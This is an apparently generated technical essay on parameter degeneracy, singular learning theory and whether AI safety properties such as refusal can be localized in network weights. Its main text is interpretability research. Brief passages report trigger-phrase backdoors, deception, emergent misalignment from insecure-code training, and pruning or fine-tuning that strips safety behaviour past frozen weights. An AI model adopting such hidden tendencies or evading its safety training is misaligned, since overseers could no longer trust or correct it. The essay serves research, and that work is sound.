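# Parameter Degeneracy and Whether Safety Properties Can Be Localized in a Neural Network

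## What it would mean for a safety property to have a location

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Parameter degeneracy means that many different settings of the weights compute the same function, or functions that do equally well on the training data. This matters to AI safety because much of the field's work involves trying to find the weights responsible for a particular property, such as those that make a chatbot refuse to help with fraud or those that store information about dangerous pathogens. Researchers who found those weights could inspect them, protect them from later changes or remove them. But if many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, that behaviour may not have a single location in the network.

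Researchers have had some reason to expect safety properties to have a location. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists work that traced safety behaviour to particular attention heads, a very small set of neurons, or directions in a model's internal activity, and then strengthened or weakened the behaviour by intervening there. How much these results establish depends on what "location" means, and the literature uses the idea in at least four senses.

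### Weights, functions, loss and activations

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the desired ones on a set of examples. The weights stay fixed after training stops. A parameter setting is an assignment of a value to every weight, and it determines a function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word-piece.

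Two models can have the same training loss but compute different functions. Suppose there are two training examples: 0 should give 0, and 1 should give 6. The functions 6x and 6x² both have zero loss on these examples, but at x = 2 the first gives 12 and the second gives 24. A safety property is mostly a claim about inputs nobody has tried, so of two models with the same loss, one may have the property and the other may not.

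Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and writes to a shared running total called the residual stream, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are banks of neurons, transform the information at each position.

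Much of the published work on location concerns activations. For instance, some of it identifies a direction in the residual stream (a pattern of activity across its coordinates) that turns refusal on or off when added or removed. Such a direction describes something the network computes at one stage, not a set of weights, and many weights upstream contribute to it. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only internal structure that does so, and need not fully explain how the model represents refusal.

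### One function, many settings

The network f(x) = a·b·x has two weights, a and b. It computes 6x when (a, b) is (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−2, −3). Neither weight equals 6 in the first setting, and b equals 6 in the second only because a happens to be 1. The 6 is therefore located in the product of the weights rather than in either weight alone.

Near (2, 3), changing a by a small amount da and b by a small amount db changes the product by about 3·da + 2·db. When db = −1.5·da, the two changes approximately cancel and the network follows the curve ab = 6, along which the function never changes. Moving in any other direction changes the function. For example, raising a alone to 2.1 makes the network compute 6.3x. Because infinitely many settings compute 6x, it is hard to say which weights carry a behaviour. Infinitely many other functions are also a short step from each of those settings, so later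 training can easily alter the behaviour without moving the weights far.

Large networks have this freedom in many directions at once, and statisticians use the learning coefficient to measure how much of it there is around a given solution.

### Which properties count as safety

Researchers test refusal, when a model declines a harmful request, more often than any other safety property, and it is easy to score. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful when the reply lacked the usual phrases of rejection. But refusal may not be a single property. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate activation direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to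 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

Another property is the absence of hazardous knowledge, which unlearning aims to achieve by changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows specified knowledge. Another is the absence of a hidden or broadly misaligned tendency, such as a disposition to deceive, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, or emergent misalignment, in which training on examples of insecure code leads a model to give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment can depend on the training method. In the open model Qwen2.5-32B, a restricted form of training produced broad misalignment, while training all the weights on the same data from the same starting point did not.

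Refusal is something a model does. The other properties are absences, and one surviving copy of the knowledge or the tendency defeats them.

Most experiments on where safety properties are located study refusal and hazardous knowledge, and their results may not carry over to deception or hidden goals. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that human categories such as "deceptive" and "self-preserving" may describe a model's behavior well without matching the internal variables that produce it.

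### Four senses of localization

| Sense | The claim about a part of the network | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Without the part, the behaviour disappears | Remove the part and see whether the behaviour fails |
| Sufficient | The part can produce the behaviour by itself | Restore only that part in a run that lacks the behaviour |
| Selective | Removing the part changes the behaviour and leaves other abilities largely intact | Remove the part and also measure performance on ordinary tasks |
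| Unique | No other part would pass the same tests | Search for alternatives |

Experimenters remove, or ablate, a part by setting its weights or activations to zero, or by overwriting its activations with average values or with values from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends using a second prompt, because it isolates one piece of information. For example, experimenters can run a model on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then copy one component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component handles information about which landmark the prompt names. This example tests necessity, because it copies a wrong activation into a healthy run. Copying a healthy activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency instead.

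Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other, and that both hold only for the kind of prompts tested. They imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so all four are necessary. But restoring the neuron's original value is enough to recover the answer, because that value already includes the results of the earlier steps.

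In the related case of the network a·b·x, setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so each weight is necessary and neither is sufficient.

In the opposite case, the output is the larger of two identical positive signals. Removing either signal changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the output. Either signal is sufficient, so only the pair is necessary. An experimenter who ablates one part at a time would score both signals as unimportant, just like idle parts, even though together they produce the whole output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats this arrangement as an OR gate. It proves that corruption tests recover every part of an AND arrangement but not every part of an OR arrangement, and that restoration tests do the reverse. Most methods for finding circuits (the sub-networks behind a task) use corruption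 and favor the smallest circuit, so they tend to keep one path of an OR arrangement, chosen arbitrarily, and drop the other.

Real networks contain something close to the two copies. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Disabling all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation again. The preference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

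Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical on every measurement that tests one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore remove the known heads first, then rank the others by how much their importance has grown. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, against 0.67 for the best conventional ranking of the intact model. The method needs a known set of heads to start from, and for most safety properties, whether such a set exists is still in question.

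Backup components usually make up for only part of what is lost when another component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is knocked out, another increases its effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at roughly 70% of what was lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of repair across several model families and sizes, but it was always incomplete on average and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Ablating a single part will therefore usually show some effect, but one that understates the part's contribution.

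Most claims to have located a safety property depend on selectivity, meaning that the identified weights affect that property much more than they affect other abilities. A model must understand a request before it can refuse it, so ablating the weights for understanding would also damage refusal. Wei and colleagues therefore searched for weights with high influence on refusals and low influence on ordinary tasks. Such weights are harder to separate when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, because unrelated features then share weights.

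A part of a network can also look more specific than it is. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 chosen neurons in a small model to zero, which cut the model's margin for the right answer to capital-city questions by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Studies usually offer this kind of evidence, but overwriting the same 12 neurons with their values from other questions had almost no effect either. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the answer depended on that constant value, and the experiment found no evidence that the neurons held anything about the particular city.

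Searches for alternatives often show that a location is not unique. In a further experiment, Yavuz used two-step riddles and found groups of 12 neurons that shift the model's answer to the intermediate step. In one riddle, for example, the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons are often enough. Among the riddles where the full group worked, subsets with no neuron in common each had this effect in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

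In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one sub-network that performs the name task in GPT-2, then searched for an alternative while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. Each performs the task alone with 100% accuracy. Deleting either one's connections from the full network lowers accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, though the shared connections may explain part of the damage. Each sub-network therefore passes tests of sufficiency and necessity, even though the other can also perform the task alone. This differs from the case of backup heads because both sub-networks exist in the undamaged model.

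None of these experiments is direct evidence of parameter degeneracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes between compensation after damage, several working circuits inside one network, and several parameter settings with equal loss. The two identical signals show redundancy within one fixed network. In the network a·b·x, different values of a and b can give the same function, although the network has no redundant parts.

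### Ways of changing the weights

Pruning ablates chosen weights by setting them to zero. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and may change every weight slightly. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, instead of altering every entry freely. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-32 update to it has about 262,000 adjustable numbers and acts along at most 32 independent directions.

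A linear subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions, such as a plane in ordinary space. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) built candidate "safety subspaces" by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and keeping the directions that account for most of the difference. An engineer can then split any later weight update into parts inside and outside the subspace and delete either one. In their tests on open models, the same directions amplified both useful and harmful learning, so the subspaces were not selective for safety, as a useful filter would require.

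### Locating, protecting and verifying

Locating a safety property means finding the weights behind a behaviour. To study the behaviour or switch it off in the present model, a researcher needs a part that is necessary and selective, but it need not be unique. To strengthen the behaviour, it is enough to find a part that is sufficient for improving it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains a pathway of neurons to carry refusal from one language to others, and presents it as sufficient for improving refusal, not as the model's complete safety mechanism. Attempts to find even a non-unique part can fail. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) looked for a site where intervention would reliably and selectively change how a hint attributed to an authority sways a model's answer, but seven patching tests found no stable, compact site. The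 mechanism may be spread out, or the tests may have been too limited to find it.

Protecting a safety property means preserving it through later changes to the weights, whether from a customer's fine-tuning or a deliberate attack. The obvious method is to freeze the important weights. This works only if the frozen weights are sufficient in a strong sense, meaning that they keep producing the behaviour whatever values the other weights take. In a·b·x, freezing a at 2 protects nothing, because training can change b alone and reach any multiple of x. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical and found that this resisted only minor changes to the model. They suggest that fine-tuning opens new pathways around the old mechanism. When the property is the absence of something, such as knowledge that has been removed, protection also requires uniqueness, because a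 second copy elsewhere in the network can restore what was removed.

Verifying a safety property means establishing that it will hold, including on inputs nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues point out that ordinary testing can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. An argument that relies on a location ("the part that does this is gone, so the model cannot do it") needs uniqueness, which is the hardest of the four senses to establish because it is a claim about every other part. But verification does not have to rely on a location. For example, multiplying a by b to get 6 is enough to prove that a·b·x never exceeds 12 for x between 0 and 2. The proof is the same whether (a, b) is (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−2, −3), and it does not require locating the 6 in a particular parameter.

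## Theory: why many parameter settings give one function

The network a·b·x computes 6x whenever ab = 6, so a curve of parameter settings gives the same function. Larger networks have many such ways to change the parameters without changing the function. Some come from the architecture and exist whatever the network has learned, while others appear only during training and depend on the solution and the data.

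### Symmetries of the architecture

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and every order gives the same function.

Rescaling gives a continuous range of equivalent settings. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its input doubles its output. A neuron with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 4 contributes 4·ReLU(3x), which equals 12·ReLU(x). Weights of 0.03 and 400 give exactly the same contribution.

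Attention heads have even more freedom. A head reads information with one matrix, W_V, and writes it back with another, W_O. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that only the product of these matrices affects the output. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore doesn't change the output. In a head with 64 internal dimensions, this gives 64² = 4,096 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the function.

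Reordering the neurons doesn't invalidate a claim about location, because the same neuron still exists under another number. Rescaling can mislead anyone who ranks weights by size, since a weight of 0.03 looks negligible and one of 400 looks crucial even though the neuron does the same thing as before. Scoring each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss with respect to it solves this problem, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. Inside an attention head, however, many weights can be mixed together without changing the head's function, and this mixing does change their individual scores.

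These symmetries alone make every such network degenerate, but the mathematician Daniel Murfet called them "boring" in his conversation with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He is interested instead in how different solutions to the same problem can have different amounts of degeneracy.

### Degeneracy that depends on the solution and the data

In a simple case, all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three less obvious sources of degeneracy and do not expect the list to be complete.

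Activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. Suppose neuron 2 is twice as active as neuron 1 on every training example. If a neuron in the next layer has weights 5 and 1 on these two inputs, it receives 7 times neuron 1's activation. Weights of 3 and 2, or 7 and 0, give the same total. The same is true for every neuron in the next layer, so one dependency among the activations creates as many free directions in parameter space as the next layer has neurons.

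Gradients passed back to a layer may also be linearly dependent. Suppose that on every example, the output responds identically to a small increase in neuron 1 or neuron 2. A weight change that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount then leaves the output unchanged, but only if the change is small. Bushnaq and colleagues note that larger changes in the same direction may still raise the loss.

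When two ReLU neurons are active on the same inputs, different weights can produce the same output on those inputs. For example, two neurons might compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), where x and y are always positive in the training data. If the output adds 3 times the first neuron to 5 times the second, it equals 3x + 5y. If the first neuron computes ReLU(x + y) instead and the 5 becomes a 2, the output is 3(x + y) + 2y, which is still 3x + 5y. However, y now affects the output through both neurons instead of only the second.

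The number of free directions grows quickly as more neurons fire together. Under Bushnaq and colleagues' formula, four neurons with four different firing patterns have 4 free directions, all of them rescalings. Two synchronized pairs have 8, and four neurons that all fire together have 16. Two attention heads that attend to the same positions also gain free directions, since each can take over part of what the other carries.

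All of these parameter changes are judged by whether they preserve the network's outputs on the training data, so they may change its outputs on other inputs. For x = −2 and y = 1, an input outside the training data, the original 3x + 5y network outputs 5 and the altered version outputs 2. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, reduces this problem in the case of dependent activations. It pushes unused weights towards zero, so variation absent from the training data tends not to affect the output. Even so, parameter settings that are equivalent on the training data may not be equally safe.

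### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Counting free directions works when moving along one leaves the others free. In Murfet's example, a model has ten parameters and its loss is a sum of eight squares, so eight parameters are constrained and two are free. The count fails when moving along one free direction stops another from being free. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for degenerate models, therefore measures volume instead.

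Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume follows a law that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out for mathematicians new to the field:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which has a smaller effect. A regular model with d parameters has one best setting, and its loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A lower λ means that near-optimal settings are more plentiful. Restricting the volume to the neighbourhood of one trained solution gives the local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss. With λ = 10, halving the allowed excess loss ε leaves only about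 one in a thousand of the settings that met the old limit.

Three losses on the unit square, where a and b each run from 0 to 1, show the difference:

| Loss | λ | m | Area with loss below 0.0001 | Area with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | about 0.00008 | about 0.0000008 |
| a² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | about 0.056 | about 0.008 |

For a² + b², the good settings fill a quarter-circle of radius 0.01. For a², they fill a strip of width 0.01, because b is free. For a²b², they fill the region where ab is at most 0.01, which runs along both axes and has an area of 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.056.

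The last loss is that of the network a·b·x when the right answer is always zero. The loss is zero whenever at least one weight is zero. At the point where both are zero, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so counting curved directions would suggest that nothing is constrained. Bushnaq and colleagues use 2λ as an effective parameter count, which gives one parameter here. When the right answer is 6x, the zero-loss settings form a smooth curve instead, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The same architecture is therefore more degenerate when the target is zero than when it is 6x.

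λ has a drawback for studying a particular behaviour in a real network, because two settings can have equal loss but compute different functions. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. They also propose measuring at a small but finite ε, since trained networks contain noise and have few exact degeneracies. For example, the loss 0.0001·w² + w⁴ behaves like w⁴ and has an apparent λ of 1/4 when the permitted loss is relatively large. When the permitted loss is very small, the w² term dominates and λ is 1/2. A network's degeneracy therefore depends on how large a change in behaviour the researcher ignores, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of cutoff as an open problem.

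### How a Bayesian learner chooses

A Bayesian learner keeps every parameter setting under consideration. It starts with a prior probability for each one and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. After n examples, the weight on a setting is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss per example. The total weight on a region of settings is e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe proved that, for large n, free energy is approximately

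F ≈ nL + λ log n

with smaller terms left out. The first part is the cost of predicting badly. The second part reflects volume: after n examples, the learner has largely discounted settings whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n. The volume that remains is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability.

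For example, a simple solution might have a loss 0.001 higher per example than a more accurate one, but a λ lower by 10. The Bayesian posterior favors the simple solution as long as 0.001·n is less than 10·log n. At n = 10,000, these terms are 10 and about 92, so it strongly favors the simple solution. At a million examples, they are 1,000 and about 138, so it favors the accurate one. The changeover comes at about 117,000 examples. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate, even though both were available from the start.

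If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ remains favored however much data is added. A λ lower by 1 multiplies a solution's odds by about n, apart from constant factors. Under Watanabe's conditions, which include a model able to represent the true distribution exactly, the expected prediction error on new data from the same source is about λ/n. So the more degenerate of two perfect solutions is more probable and, in this setting, expected to predict better.

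A lower λ does not make a solution simpler in the everyday sense, or closer to what its designers wanted. Joar Skalse's essay *my criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) describes a 15-parameter model of polynomials, built so that the intuitively less plausible polynomial has the lower λ. Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular parameterization, not a function's intrinsic complexity. The two agreed on most of the mathematics, and Murfet accepted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. On safety, Levine makes the related point that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

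### Tests on trained networks

Wang and Murfet tried to use λ to control which of two equally good solutions training finds. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, like "(())", or not, like "())(". They left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network could therefore classify the training data perfectly by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. The excluded strings show which rule a network learned, because only a network that counts accepts them. Across 100 networks trained on the original data, average accuracy on these strings was 0.310, so most had learned to count.

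The researchers then estimated how giving extra weight to each training example would change λ at the two solutions. Strings that are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for nesting and hardly affected it for counting. With more of these strings in the data, all 100 retrained networks learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.004. The opposite intervention, adding strings with nearly equal counts, raised accuracy to 0.497. Both rules give the same label to every added string, so these changes did not come from labels that favored one rule over the other.

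One of the two interventions worked, but not as intended. Adding nearly equal strings was meant to raise λ for counting, but it lowered λ for both solutions. It lowered λ more for nesting, so the relative advantage still moved in the predicted direction. The result is good evidence that differences in λ can help predict which solution ordinary training finds, though it comes from a single artificial task, and the added strings may also have influenced training in other ways.

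In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet varied the weight given to repeated sequences when training a 3-million-parameter language model. Training on these sequences produces induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Removing the relevant words from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Networks trained normally had one or sometimes two, while those trained with four times the weight on these words often had three. The number of places where a network performs a function can therefore depend on how often that function is needed to predict the training data.

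*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. The paper derives formulas for λ in networks trained to add numbers modulo a prime p, with one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. A typical network that has learned the rule has λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden neurons. For memorizing networks, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

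The measurements fit the idea that training moves to a more degenerate solution. Over 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, λ, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. After the networks had generalized, λ kept falling while the average curvature of the loss began to rise, so flatness in the ordinary sense of low average curvature cannot substitute for λ.

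The formulas, however, give the reverse of the expected order. With these values of p and K, λ is about 2,800 to 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for a typical network that has learned the rule. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and so counts fewer parameters. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ would be lower if the final network effectively used fewer distinct neurons. The network would have to use fewer than about 340 of its 1,024 neurons for λ to fall below the top of the memorizing range. But in their experiments the final λ kept growing in proportion to width, which they take as a sign that wide networks are not just small solutions with spare neurons attached. The evidence that generalizing solutions have lower λ in this task therefore comes from the measured curves.

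### What degeneracy implies for localization

Because so many settings are equivalent, an individual weight is a poor unit for describing where a behaviour is, but the behaviour may still have a location. The neuron that carries the influence of y differs between the two versions of the 3x + 5y network, but the total influence of y across the same pair of neurons is 5 in both. A claim about the pair therefore stays true when the weights change, unlike a claim about one of the neurons.

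Free changes inside an attention head also leave the product of its two matrices the same, and smooth, reversible changes of coordinates do not change λ. Murfet described to Filan a version of λ for part of a network, in which the researcher freezes every weight outside one attention head and measures how much freedom the head's own weights have. The resulting number does not depend on how the component's internal coordinates are arranged, but the researcher must still decide which component to examine.

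Bushnaq and colleagues also want to describe the whole network in a form that the free changes cannot affect. They show that the freedom created by dependent activations or synchronized neurons can always be used to remove connections. The 3x + 5y network has two incoming connections in the version where each neuron reads one input, and three in the mixed version. Its structure is easier to see in the sparser version. They conjecture that a real network would be easier to interpret when described this way.

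They also argue that degeneracy may favour modular networks, whose parts have few connections between them. If two modules do not interact, moving along a free direction in one does not affect the free directions in the other, so the network has the free directions of both. When one module depends on activations in the other, some of those directions are no longer free. Under simplifying assumptions, the reduction in freedom depends on the logarithm of the connection's strength. If the permitted loss is 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.01 or less counts as absent, and one of strength 0.1 reduces freedom half as much as one of strength 1.

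If training prefers lower λ, it should prefer modular solutions, other things being equal. That would be encouraging for localization, but the argument is heuristic. Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out how much extra freedom comes from changing the connections between modules, and they acknowledge that most good solutions to real tasks may not be modular. Even in a modular network, refusal or the absence of a hidden goal need not correspond to a single module.

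### Whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner

Developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants, not Bayesian inference. SGD starts from one random setting and repeatedly adjusts it using small batches of examples. Because it follows a single path, it may never come near the region with the most volume, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs whole regions by their volume. This difference is the main objection to applying the theory to real networks. The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* concedes that volume concentrates around the most degenerate points, but says there is no apparent mechanism that would attract SGD to them. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification at present, and Levine lists it as an open problem.

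Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also differs from Bayesian learning in known ways. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the noise in SGD varies with direction and with the current weights, and that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

SGD can favor some parameter settings over others even when λ is the same for all of them. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a two-weight network to output its input, using noisy labels. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is equally good, and λ is 1/2 at every point on that curve. SGD reached the curve quickly and then drifted along it until both weights were 1 or both were −1. The random updates from individual examples are smallest at those two points, where their average squared size is 8, compared with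 17 when the weights are 2 and 1/2. In larger networks, the setting SGD reached depended on the noise in the labels. If one output has 16 times the label variance of another, their analysis predicts that the first layer stretches the corresponding coordinate twice as much, and the trained networks closely matched predictions of this kind.

This second kind of preference partly helps localization. If training reliably selects a few of the infinitely many equivalent settings, trained weights may be more meaningful than the symmetries alone would suggest. But the selection also depends on incidental choices. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as the product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged, SGD drove all the weights to zero.

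Several replies narrow the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes the kind of mechanism the forum post found missing. The paper studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, after it has reached zero loss. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, where λ is 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. Around the line b = 0, the low-loss valley widens as a approaches zero, and the noise carries the weights towards the wider part. Larsson's calculation indicates that they eventually reach the line a = 0, where λ is lower, and stay there. The general result covers smooth (analytic) losses and describes how the weights should move in the limit of small steps. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to that limit, and the method does not directly extend to the uneven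 noise of ordinary SGD.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that its local steady state, if it has one, resembles a flattened version of the Bayesian distribution, adjusted for which settings SGD can reach. They report experimental support across several models and datasets. Levine also cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. The state of the evidence is still roughly as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes it: confirmation for Bayesian learning in small models, and conjecture for SGD. The bracket experiment provides some of the more direct support for the conjecture, but Wang and Murfet themselves call the connection a hypothesis.

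Researchers can also use the theory without assuming that training resembles Bayesian inference. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) starts from the trained weights and uses a penalty on distance to keep the analysis close to them, so the Bayesian calculation describes only that neighbourhood. A trained network's symmetries and free directions exist regardless of which process found it, so the case against treating single weights as locations does not depend on how SGD behaves. SGD's behaviour does matter for predicting which solution training will reach, and for the argument that training favours modular networks.

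## Small networks: shared neurons and competing explanations

A neuron seems a better location for a behaviour than a single weight because reordering or rescaling a layer preserves each neuron's role, although a neuron may have several roles at once. Researchers have studied such shared neurons mainly in networks small enough to analyse completely, where they either know the parts in advance or can test every candidate explanation.

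### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, in a small network that squeezes its inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write this network as

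x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strength of each feature, from 0 to 1. The matrix W maps the features into the narrow layer, Wᵀ (the same weights with rows and columns swapped) maps them back, and b is an adjustable constant for each output. When few features are active at once, training can arrange them in the narrow layer like the corners of a regular polygon.

With three features and two neurons, the polygon is an equilateral triangle, and the features lie at 120 degrees to one another:

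- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activities of the two neurons when that feature is fully active. To read a feature, the network multiplies the layer's activity by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With b at zero, ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the output is 1, 0, 0, the same as the input. This also works for the other two features, so two neurons can carry three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

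Errors appear when features are active at the same time. If features 1 and 2 are both fully active, their outputs are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are fully active, their directions cancel and every output is zero.

The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a neuron each, leave out feature 3 and always output that feature's average. If each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off, the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for the dedicated neurons. At p = 0.05 these are about 0.004 and 0.048, so the triangle's error is about twelve times smaller. The errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that the dedicated neurons have the lower error. Sharing neurons works better when inputs are sparse because rare features seldom coincide, whereas an omitted feature causes an error every time it appears.

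### Deleting a neuron, a direction or a column of weights

Setting the first neuron to zero erases feature 1. Features 2 and 3 become (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), which are still distinct, but their readouts fall from 1 to 0.75. The neuron is therefore necessary for feature 1 but not fully selective for it. An experimenter who checked only feature 1 would miss the effect on the other two and conclude that the neuron stores feature 1.

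Setting the second neuron to zero leaves feature 1 intact and turns features 2 and 3 both into (−0.5, 0). The network then outputs 0.25 for both features whichever of the two is active, and no later layer could tell which one it was. If feature 2 marked harmful requests and feature 3 marked medical ones, deleting neurons could not remove feature 2 and keep feature 3.

Feature 2 still has a definite direction, however. Removing all activity along (−0.5, 0.87) eliminates feature 2 and leaves the other two distinct, at 0.75 of their strength. They weaken because their directions overlap with feature 2's. This effect is smaller in larger layers, where directions can be closer to perpendicular.

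In this network, feature 2 can be deleted even more cleanly by editing the weights. W has a column of two weights for each feature, and the column for feature 2 holds −0.5 and 0.87. Setting those two weights to zero removes feature 2, and features 1 and 3 each still read exactly 1 when active alone. So although superposition prevents feature 2 from being located in a single neuron, it can still be located in these two weights.

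### Superposition and degeneracy

The triangle shows both superposition, in which one part serves many functions, and degeneracy, in which many arrangements produce the same function. Rotating all three directions by the same angle preserves the angles between them and leaves every reading unchanged, so the network computes the same function. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the directions are (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). Deleting the first neuron erased feature 1 before the rotation, but now it merges features 1 and 2 and leaves feature 3 intact. A neuron's role in this layer therefore depends on an arbitrary rotation.

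The network a·b·x is degenerate although no features share neurons in it. In a layer of ReLU neurons, features can share neurons, which is called superposition, even though the layer can no longer rotate freely. The remedies also differ: a researcher can deal with superposition by choosing a better unit, such as a direction instead of a neuron, while degeneracy requires a description that stays the same across all equivalent parameter settings.

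### Computing with shared weights

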